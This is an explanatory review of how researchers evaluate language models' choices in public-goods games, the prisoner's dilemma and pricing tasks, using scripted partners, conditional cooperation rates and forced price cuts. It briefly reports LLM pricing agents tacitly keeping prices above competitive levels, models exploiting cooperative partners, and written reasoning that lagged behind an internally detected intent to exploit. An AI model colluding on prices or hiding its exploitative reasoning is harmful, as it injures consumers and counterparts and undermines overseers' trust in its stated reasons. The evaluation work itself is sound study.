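Opening with 2 units can also be reasonable if a player thinks its partners may be real players who respond to what it does, because giving nothing at first might discourage them. This is true even though the player could observe its partners without giving anything and still give 20 units in the last five rounds.

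Huynh and colleagues therefore separated contributions made before and after *settlement*, the point from which no further contributions could change the outcome. With partners who gave 0, settlement usually came after round 6. The pool then held fewer than 24 units, and six players giving the maximum for the four remaining rounds could add only 96, leaving it short of 120. With partners who gave 4, the pool reached 120 after round 5 or 6. The table shows the average units given per game.

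| Model | Before settlement, partners give 0 | Before settlement, partners give 4 | After settlement, partners give 0 | After settlement, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

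Qwen gave 17.8 units while its partners gave nothing, but this may have been an attempt to get them to contribute. The 12.1 units it gave after settlement are clearer evidence, because no belief about the partners could justify them. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped giving after settlement, so their early contributions could have been a reasonable attempt to start cooperation. An evaluator who looked only at total contributions would have put Gemini's 13.9 units in the same category as Qwen's 29.9.

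Qwen gave 18.1 units on average beside partners who always gave 2 and 29.9 beside partners who gave nothing. It was responding to its partners, so "habit" doesn't describe its behaviour here very well. It looks more like an attempt to make up for the missing contributions, which Qwen continued after success had become impossible. "Habit" describes Grok better, because it opened with 4 in about half of its games and usually repeated its opening move. That opening move explained 74% of the variation in its total, while the type of partner explained only 2%.

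### Concern for the partners

When its partners always give 2, a model that contributes 20 protects their money as well as its own. A model that gives when its own best response is zero might therefore be acting for the group, although the count of 186 treats this as a mistake. The expected amounts, which follow from the rules, show where self-interest and concern for the group would lead to different choices.

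| Risk of disaster | Model's own money if it gives 20 | If it gives 0 | All six players' money if it gives 20 | If it gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 120 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 28 | 120 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 120 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 120 | 14 |

A model that maximised the group's money would give nothing at a risk of 0.1 and 20 at 0.3, while one that maximised its own money would give nothing at either level. None of the five models followed either pattern. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 20.0 at both levels, Qwen 18.0 at both, Claude 20.4 and 21.8, and Grok 30.8 and 32.0.

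Giving 20 at a risk of 0.1 makes sense for a risk-neutral model only if it values a unit for a partner at more than 1.6 units for itself. Strong risk aversion could also explain the choice, since a very cautious player may prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40.

### Contributing at zero risk

When the risk is zero, no disaster threatens anyone's money, so neither risk aversion nor concern for the group can explain a contribution. Huynh and colleagues tested this case in self-play, with six copies of one model. The table shows the average contribution per player at zero risk under three prompts.

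| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt gives the player no explicit goal. It says that the group "must" reach 120, calls the pool a "climate account", and twice hints at an equal split. A player could therefore fairly read the task as reaching 120, the only target in the prompt. The neutral version removed "must" and the climate language but kept both hints. Another version removed the hints but kept "must", and Huynh and colleagues did not test it at zero risk. No version removed both "must" and the hints.

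Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk when told that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Stating this goal probably clarified the task, since it can't have worked by making them care less about the others, who had nothing to lose. If so, their earlier contributions reflected an unclear goal more than a fixed habit or an inability to understand the game.

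The sentence states a goal and also makes that goal selfish. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects without a version that states a group goal. They also tested only one wording and never used it with scripted partners. Qwen's zero-risk contributions fell by almost three-quarters when the prompt stated the goal, so much of its giving after settlement might disappear too. Grok's probably would not, since it still gave 36.7 units at zero risk.

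Arithmetic errors are another possible explanation for late contributions. The prompt listed every past move but not the running total, so a model had to add up the pool itself. Three models evidently could, since they stopped at about the right time. Qwen and Grok kept giving, but both were versions without a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only the decision, so they had little room to calculate. Miscounting can't explain Grok's contributions at zero risk, because the size of the pool makes no difference there.

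Under the original prompt, the four models other than Grok gave close to 20 units on average at every positive risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. Stating the selfish goal made only GPT-5.6 Luna respond strongly to the size of a positive risk. Luna then gave 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9, while Claude and Gemini stayed near 20 at both.

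### Correct answers, unchanged moves

To check whether the models understood the stakes, Huynh and colleagues repeated some self-play games and questioned one player, in separate calls, in rounds 1, 5 and 10. All 3,600 answers about the rules were correct.

Another question asked which earns more on average, giving 2 every round and reaching the target or giving nothing and missing it. Claude was always right, Gemini was right 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At a risk of 0.1, these three said in 97% of their answers from rounds 1 and 5 that giving nothing earns more. Yet they gave an average of 20.1 units at that risk, almost the same as the 20.3 they gave at 0.9. Grok was right 46% of the time. Qwen always answered that giving nothing earns more but still gave 18 units.

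This makes it unlikely that the three more accurate models misjudged the stakes, but the question required less reasoning than playing the game. It presented two complete outcomes to compare, whereas a player has to think of the comparison and predict how the others will act. Huynh and colleagues also didn't ask the question at zero risk, where the models' contributions are hardest to justify.

The wording of a comprehension question matters for models as well as people. Huynh and colleagues also asked Claude how much cash a player would end up with after giving nothing in every round and missing the target. Claude answered correctly in rounds 1 and 10 but was mostly wrong in round 5. Its wrong answers matched a different reading, in which the player starts from the money it still has, so they left this question out of their main analysis.

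### One missing payment

Huynh and colleagues also ran 1,500 games that mixed every pair of models in different numbers. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in all 60 games at the risks used for the mixed groups. Five copies of Gemini with one Qwen reached it in 11 of 30. Six copies of GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 47 of 60 games, but five copies with one Qwen succeeded in 9 of 30.

Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. A group in which everyone gives 2 enters the last round with 108 units, so it still needs 2 from each of its six members. In that position, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1%. Groups of one Qwen with five Claudes or five Groks had usually given more than 108 units by then, and they succeeded in all 30 games.

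The scripted games confirm that Qwen was responsible for the missed targets. When Qwen played with five partners that always gave 2, its group missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by exactly 2 units. When Gemini took Qwen's place, the group never missed.

In the mixed groups, 323 games that included Qwen failed, and changing its last-round zeros to 2 would have saved 298 of them. Huynh and colleagues call this arithmetic rather than a tested intervention. The calculation is stronger than most of its kind because players moved simultaneously in the last round, so nobody could have reacted to the change. It doesn't show what a different model in Qwen's seat would have done in earlier rounds, or whether changing one seat would have been enough in groups with several Qwens.

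Qwen seems to have given nothing in the last round because of the round number rather than out of selfishness. At a risk of 0.9, with partners who always gave 2, keeping its last 2 units left it with 22 units and a 90% chance of losing them all. A player trying to free-ride would skip mainly when the others could reach the target without it. GPT-5.6 Luna did this, skipping 53% of the time when the others' fair shares were enough and 2% when its own was needed. Qwen skipped 93% of the time in both cases. The share of Qwen players who gave nothing in the last round also depended on the prompt, ranging from 41% to 100% across versions.

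GPT-5.6 Luna's more strategic behaviour caused a different problem in self-play. Groups that entered the last round with exactly 108 units succeeded in 92% of games, but groups with 110 to 118 units succeeded in only 27%, because too many copies relied on another copy to contribute when the group had a little to spare.

A tournament that ranked players by earnings within their own group would put Qwen first and hide the damage it did. All six players face the same outcome, so whoever gives least has the highest expected payoff. In groups of five Geminis and one Qwen at a risk of 0.9, Qwen's expected payoff averaged 9.5 units and each Gemini's 9.2, while a Gemini in an all-Gemini group could expect 20.

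Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy others that earn more. With six agents in a single group, the process favoured Qwen. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, it favoured Gemini at risks of 0.5 and 0.9, because Gemini agents often played with each other and kept the full benefit.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition to the scripted games would be to tell the player to maximize its own money in one version and the group's combined money in another. After settlement, the player should give nothing under either goal, so continued contributions under both would point to habit or misunderstanding. With partners who always give 2 and a risk of 0.3, the player should give 0 under the selfish goal and 20 under the group goal. A model that gave 20 under both would not be following its stated goal.

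To test for arithmetic errors, the evaluator could show the running total and say whether the target is within reach. The study's software had an option to show the total, but no condition used it. This display should be crossed with the stated goals, because a model might need both the total and a goal to stop contributing. If showing the total ends contributions after settlement, miscounting probably caused them. Adding a zero-risk condition to the scripted games would be simpler, because every contribution would be useless from the first round and the model would have nothing to add up or learn about its partners.

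An evaluator can distinguish between kinds of habit by changing the game's numbers. In the original game, 2 is the fair share per round, the middle option and the amount in the prompt's hints. If the evaluator removes the hints, lowers the target to 60 and allows contributions of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the fair share falls to 1 per round while the middle option is still 2. A model that splits the burden equally will then contribute 1, and a model that picks the middle option will contribute 2.

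For Grok, the evaluator could start with all the money in the pool and ask the model how much to withdraw each round. A model that simply favours the number 4 would withdraw everything, while one that prefers a full pool would withdraw 0.

Testing for concern for the partners requires a comparison with a version in which giving helps them. The evaluator could run the same scripted history up to settlement twice, then let later contributions disappear as before in one version and go to the partners in the other. If Qwen gave 12 units when they disappeared and 13 when the partners received them, almost none of its giving would be evidence of concern. If Claude gave 0 units in the first version and 8 in the second, most of the 8 would be evidence of concern, provided that the prompt described the two versions in equally neutral terms.

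## Inferring a strategy from repeated play against scripted opponents

In most repeated games, a move can bring a later benefit because the partner reacts to it, unlike a contribution made after settlement in the pool game, which could no longer change anything. A model may therefore cooperate to keep its partner cooperating, or it may cooperate with everyone. Its overall cooperation rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators estimate a *conditional strategy*, the chance that the model cooperates after each kind of previous round.

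### Four rates instead of one

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways. Two letters can name each one, with the model's move first: CC (both cooperated), CD (the model cooperated and its partner defected), DC (the reverse) and DD (both defected). For each state, the estimate is

cooperation rate = times the model cooperated in the next round ÷ times the state occurred

Some classic strategies have simple profiles. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1.

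| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Against a partner that always cooperates, all four strategies stay in mutual cooperation (CC), so an evaluator could not tell them apart even after a thousand rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write complete strategies, then ran these as programs for 1,000 rounds per match. The strategies written to be cooperative cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds, regardless of which model had written them.

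The script therefore has to defect, and later it has to return to cooperation. If players make no errors, six rounds are enough.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |

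Round 4 identifies the unconditional cooperator, and round 5 identifies win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both still defect in round 5, when the script returns to cooperating. They differ only in round 6, when tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting. If the script defected to the end, their moves would be identical.

The evaluator controls only the partner's half of each state. A model that never defects can't reach DC or DD, so its rates there stay unknown. Reversing some moves at random can solve this. Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves in some matches, which eventually brings nearly any strategy into all four states. If a language model chooses move by move, the evaluator should tell it that reversals can happen, because otherwise its record will contain an unexplained defection that it never chose.

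### How much data each rate needs

The table shows invented results from ten games of 41 rounds, which give 400 decisions with a previous round.

| Previous round | Times it occurred | Model cooperated next | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 200 | 190 | 95% | ±3 points |
| CD | 40 | 10 | 25% | ±13 points |
| DC | 20 | 10 | 50% | ±22 points |
| DD | 140 | 28 | 20% | ±7 points |

The margin comes from the usual approximation, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 20 and p = 0.5, it is 1.96 × 0.112, or about 22 points. The true rate after DC, the row that distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger, could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 observations. A script that often resumes cooperation while the model is defecting would produce them faster than more games of the same kind.

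The formula treats the decisions as independent, but decisions within a game share a history. If the model settles into defection early in one game, that game supplies dozens of similar observations. Resampling whole games gives a more accurate margin of error.

### What older models did

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reported an early example of an unforgiving response. The version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* added human players. In a ten-round game, GPT-4 faced a partner that defected once and otherwise cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the prompt warned that the partner could make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3. The partner's moves were the same with and without the warning, so GPT-4's response depended on how it interpreted the defection. The first result therefore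 doesn't establish a fixed tendency to hold grudges.

In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 games of 100 rounds against random opponents whose chance of cooperating ranged from 0 to 100%. Llama 2 mostly defected against opponents that cooperated in less than 60 to 70% of rounds, and its cooperation rose sharply above that threshold. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it nearly always cooperated.

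Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, fits Llama 3's play against random opponents better than Fontana and colleagues' description of the model as strategic and exploitative. A random opponent doesn't react, so defection always earns more against it. The opponent that always cooperates is the most profitable to exploit, yet it was the only one Llama 3 didn't exploit. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, the first defection comes in round 10 on average, so a grim trigger player would cooperate in about 10% of 100 rounds. It would cooperate in every round against an opponent that never defects.

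Fontana and colleagues also reached grim trigger by fitting named strategies to the games, a common alternative to estimating four separate rates. In a simple version, the evaluator works out what each strategy would have done against the same partner and assumes that a player departs from its strategy with probability e. The likelihood of a game under that strategy is then

(1 − e)^(moves that match) × e^(moves that differ)

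Suppose a model plays C, C, C, D, D, C against the six-round script above. Tit-for-tat matches every move and grim trigger misses one, so with e = 5% the game is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. With e = 20%, it is only four times as likely. The method then finds the mixture of strategies that makes all the games most likely. That mixture can include only strategies on the evaluator's list, so even the best match may be poor.

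In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with ten classic strategies as possible opponents and collected almost 32,000 decisions from language models. Each round had a stated chance of being the last. The table shows cooperation rates from two tournaments in which that chance was 10%. Scripts made up most of the starting population in one tournament, and language models did in the other.

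| Model | Other players | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly scripts | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly scripts | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

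The three models look identical after mutual cooperation but differ widely after a betrayal (CD). GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate after a betrayal also tripled between the two tournaments, which shouldn't happen if its choice depended only on the previous round. Chance may explain part of the change, but the model probably also responded to the partner's earlier behavior.

In another tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its decisions, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as "pure, unconditional cooperation". But matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so the high overall rate mostly reflects opening moves. After a betrayal, the model cooperated only 16.7% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros count five retaliations, which together with that rate imply that it cooperated in one of six such decisions. No match continued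 after a round in which the model itself had defected (DC or DD).

### Newer models and the partners they met

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma games, each scripted opponent followed one of 13 strategies. The prompts specified ten rounds and labeled the options with neutral letters. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over games and opponents.

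| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 9 | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Newer versions of these models already exist, and Affonso found large changes between generations from the same company, so the figures are a poor guide to later versions. The large contrasts are still informative. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even after its partner had, so hostile partners can't explain its low cooperation rate.

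The finer distinctions between strategies are less well supported. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" that resembles grim trigger because it cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds after a defection, but plain tit-for-tat would score 0% on that measure. The two pooled rates combine CC with DC, and only the rate after DC would show whether Gemini forgives a partner that returns to cooperation. Affonso gives Opus 4.6 the milder label "strict reciprocator", but it forgave only slightly more often, in eight of 179 decisions (4.5%) compared with five of 181 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 forgave less often than either and meets the stated thresholds for a grudge-holder, yet it is listed as a strict reciprocator.

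The models also faced different partners. Nine larger models played only against scripts, with one game per combination, while the other 16 also played against each other. Affonso reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds and the four larger Claude models in about 70%, and suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. However, partners had just defected before 50% of Haiku's decisions, compared with only 28% of Opus 4.6's.

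An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by applying Haiku's own two rates to Opus's mix of partner moves:

0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

Haiku's actual rate after round 1 was 37% and Opus's was 68%, so the adjustment removes almost half the gap. It may remove too much, because some partners react to the model's moves, so a model that defects more often provokes more defection from them.

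### The last round

If the players know when the game ends, a defection in the last round can't bring retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro defected in all 61 of its final rounds. Including these rounds in its conditional cooperation rates makes it look less reciprocal than it was earlier. If its partners cooperated just before the final round as often as before other rounds, leaving out the final round would raise its rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated from 77.5% to about 87%.

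Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating in round 10 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backward from the end. A tit-for-tat player would also cooperate in round 10 if its partner had cooperated in round 9. The evaluator should report the last round separately, or use a random ending so that the models don't know which round is last.

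A random ending still leaves a selfish reason to cooperate with a partner that reacts. With a grim-trigger partner, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, cooperation pays at least as much when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. The 10% and 25% chances of ending in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments satisfy this condition, and the 75% chance doesn't. A model that cooperates in the longer games and defects in the shortest may have no liking for cooperation at all.

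### Longer memories and hidden mixtures

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents. The prompt didn't name the game, though a model might still recognise it from the payoffs. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23.

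The four-rate method would score this game as 6 out of 7 after CC and 0 out of 22 after DC. These rates describe a player that defects at random about once in seven rounds of mutual cooperation and then never cooperates again. The model may instead have changed its strategy as it grew confident that its partner would always cooperate. That fits better with its reasoning in these games, where Das and Dube found that such confidence usually led to a decision to defect. Separate estimates for early and late rounds would show this change.

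A more direct test for longer memory uses two scripts that end with the same move after different histories. In one, the partner cooperates nine times and then defects. In the other, it alternates and also defects in round 10. If the model cooperates in round 10 of both games, the last round is CD in both, and a strategy based only on that round would give the same chance of cooperating in round 11. A large difference between the two cooperation rates in round 11 would show that earlier rounds matter.

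Switching the partner's strategy partway through a game shows how long the tested model's old behaviour lasts. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the partner's strategy from cooperation to defection and back. Testing both directions is useful because a model that detects a switch to defection within two rounds may take much longer to detect a switch to cooperation.

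The amount of history in the prompt can also change the result. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds against a partner that always defected. When its prompt contained the whole game so far, it then drifted back to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. But it kept defecting when the prompt contained only the latest ten rounds, a difference that would not have shown up in a ten-round test.

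A short history also limits what the model can infer about its partner. Das and Dube showed their model only the last ten rounds, and several opponents can look identical over that span. Once mutual defections filled the record, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as an opponent that always defects. Its final identification was wrong in almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds, and in 94.6% of those it had considered the right opponent earlier in its reasoning. Its defections against tit-for-tat may reflect a failed inference more than an unwillingness to cooperate.

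The tit-for-tat games split into two groups, depending on whether the model recognised its partner, so an average over all the games would not describe either group. Sampling can produce a similar split if a model settles on different approaches in different games. Suppose a model cooperates after 50% of betrayals, and each game contains four betrayals. If the model decides afresh each time, it will respond the same way to all four in about one game in eight. If it follows a forgiving rule in half of its games and an unforgiving rule in the other half, it will respond the same way to all four in every game. Listing the results game by game is enough to distinguish these two cases.

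### Forcing a price cut

Economists face the same identification problem when pricing programs keep prices high. Two sellers may charge above the competitive level because each would punish a price cut, or because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable. The two cases look the same while prices stay high, just as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same in CC.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied simple reinforcement-learning programs that set prices repeatedly, with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. Once the programs had settled on high prices, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned to. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually climbed back.

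The invented figures below show how to read such a test. They give the profit of the seller that the evaluator forces to cut.

| Period | No cut | Cut, rival retaliates | Cut, rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 45 | 54 |

If the rival retaliates against a one-period price cut, the seller loses 5 in total, so it has good reason to keep its price high. If the rival ignores the cut, the seller gains 4, and its usual high price suggests that it has failed to learn that cutting is profitable. The rival is the focal agent here because its response is evidence about the rival, while the seller acts as a scripted partner for the period of the cut.

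An agent that cuts its price after a scripted competitor does may be punishing the competitor, or it may earn more in the next period at the lower price. Punishment is a better explanation if the agent goes below its most profitable price for that period and later returns to the old level. Forcing the competitor to raise its price is a useful comparison, because an agent that merely follows the competitor's last price will follow it upwards as well. The evaluator should also run the same starting point without a forced change, since prices may have been about to move anyway.

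*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended this research to language models. Its pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went. An analysis of situations outside normal play suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. A forced price cut is harder to arrange with language models, because an agent may carry written plans from one period to the next. After the cut, its notes describe a plan it didn't follow, and it may react to that mismatch as well as to its rival.

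A retaliatory response shows that the rival's price depends on what its competitor does, in a way that can keep prices high, but not that the rival intends to keep them high. Calvano and colleagues' programs produced the whole pattern after learning only which prices had been profitable after which earlier prices. A language model may write out its reasons, but these can be incomplete. In one of Das and Dube's games, a tool for reading the model's internal activity detected the idea of exploitation 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote "exploit".

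The evaluator can learn a little more by running two versions of the price cut, one in which the scripted competitor announces that it is clearing old stock and one in which it says nothing. If the tested agent retaliates only against the unexplained cut, it is responding to the apparent reason for a move, as GPT-4 did when its prompt mentioned mistakes. If it retaliates equally in both versions, it may be following a fixed rule or may not believe the announcement.

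## Whether the result holds among live agents

A seller that punishes a scripted price cut may never do so in a real market, where its rivals may not cut prices or may cut them in ways the test didn't cover. Every result obtained with scripted partners has this limit, because a deployed model works with partners that react to it and to each other.

### When a scripted result should carry over

Suppose an evaluator has measured how often a model answers requests after each kind of history. Its overall rate in a live group is the sum, over all histories, of

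(how often the history occurs) × (the model's answering rate after it)

Scripted tests can measure how a model responds to a given history, but live partners largely determine how often each history occurs. The scripts must therefore include the histories that live partners will produce. If every script asks once and politely, the evaluator never learns what the model does after a reminder. Suppose the model answers 80% of first requests and 20% of reminders, and 30% of live requests are reminders. Its live rate is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, compared with 80% in the scripted tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* states a similar condition for trained agents, which do well with held-out partners only if self-play has explored behaviour like that of those partners.

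The model must also see live partners as the same kind of partner as the scripted ones, or its rates will change even after identical histories. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one sentence in the prompt identifying the scripted peers' group affected how far a model conformed to their answers. Membership of a meaningless group had more effect than a real difference in architecture or species. The peers answered once and never replied to the model, and the paper leaves open whether the effect carries over to peers that do reply. A live partner's messages could strengthen or undo the label's effect.

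Finally, feedback between agents must not create situations that the scripts left out or barely sampled. Suppose two copies of a model ask each other for something every round. Each copy answers with probability h if the other has just helped and r if the other has just refused. Their long-run answering rate is

r / (1 − h + r)

With h = 95% and r = 5%, the predicted rate is 50%. If r is really 10%, the rate is 67%, so a 5-point error in one measurement becomes a 17-point error in the prediction. A script that always helps would not measure r at all.

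Feedback can also reverse the effect of a rule. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared groups of language models with human groups in classic experiments. In a public goods game, first-round contributions were close to human ones for eight of eleven models. Contributions fall over later rounds in human groups, but they did not in the model groups. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them for four of the nine models that could be compared. Contributions fell furthest in the groups that punished most. The paper concludes that the models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people, though falling contributions could also have provoked the punishment. A scripted punisher that acts at random times would separate these explanations.

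### Keeping one partner or changing partners

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models played each other in every combination, with no scripted partners. When they played only once, nearly all of them defected. In repeated play, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the prompt showed the last three rounds.

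In one repeated version, the players stayed together. In two others, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. One of these also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Model | Same partner | New partners, own records | New partners, longer records |
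|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.627 | 0.284 | 0.146 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.535 | 0.399 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| Average | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

Changing partners removed almost half of the gain from cooperation, and the longer records reduced it further. The ranking also nearly reversed. The margins of error are wide, often above 0.1, so small differences in rank mean little, but the fall from 0.650 to 0.089 is hard to attribute to chance. The individual figures are earnings, so Qwen's lead with new partners doesn't show that it cooperated most. It may have gained from partners that cooperated while it didn't.

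The models' responses changed as well as their earnings. With new partners, they cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. A tit-for-tat player would not do this, and an evaluator who had tested the models only with one constant partner would not have predicted it. Tewolde and colleagues found that, in the versions with new partners, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players far more often in their written reasoning and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity. Because all the players were live, the lower earnings combine each model's own change with its partners' reactions. Showing a model the same saved record, once as its partner's history with it and once as a stranger's history with others, would isolate the model's own change.

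*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) makes a similar comparison, between "fixed" and "shuffled" partners. Confusingly, a "fixed" partner there is one live agent that stays for all 100 rounds, and its moves are not scripted. In the shuffled condition, the tested agent was told that its partner would change, got no history of any particular partner, and played an agent without memory.

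Human players in an earlier experiment cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a constant partner and 28.5% with changing ones. The five small open models mostly didn't follow this pattern. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions and earned 300 points in each. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round, so Qwen's partner must have cooperated in all 100 rounds too. These games therefore don't show how Qwen responds to defection.

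### Groups that match while their members differ

A live group can also produce the expected total for the wrong reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, each player chose one move and played it against all its neighbours, either on a grid of 625 players or on an irregular network of 604. In control versions, the neighbours changed every round.

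The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and kept Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's. Some of the agreement on the average therefore comes from how they chose the model. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Setting | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
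|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Cooperation among the models fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But the individual agents were much more alike than people were, except on the irregular network. In two of the four settings, identical agents that cooperated at random came closer to the human distribution than Llama 4 did, though they had the advantage of being set to the human average. Changing the neighbours lowered human cooperation on both networks but raised Llama 4's cooperation on the irregular one.

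The conditional rules differed even more. For players on the grid who had just cooperated, the model's chance of cooperating again was typically off from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random only reduced this error to about 26 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching aggregate human behavior may be enough to forecast aggregate behavior under similar conditions, but not to explain how individuals respond to a change.

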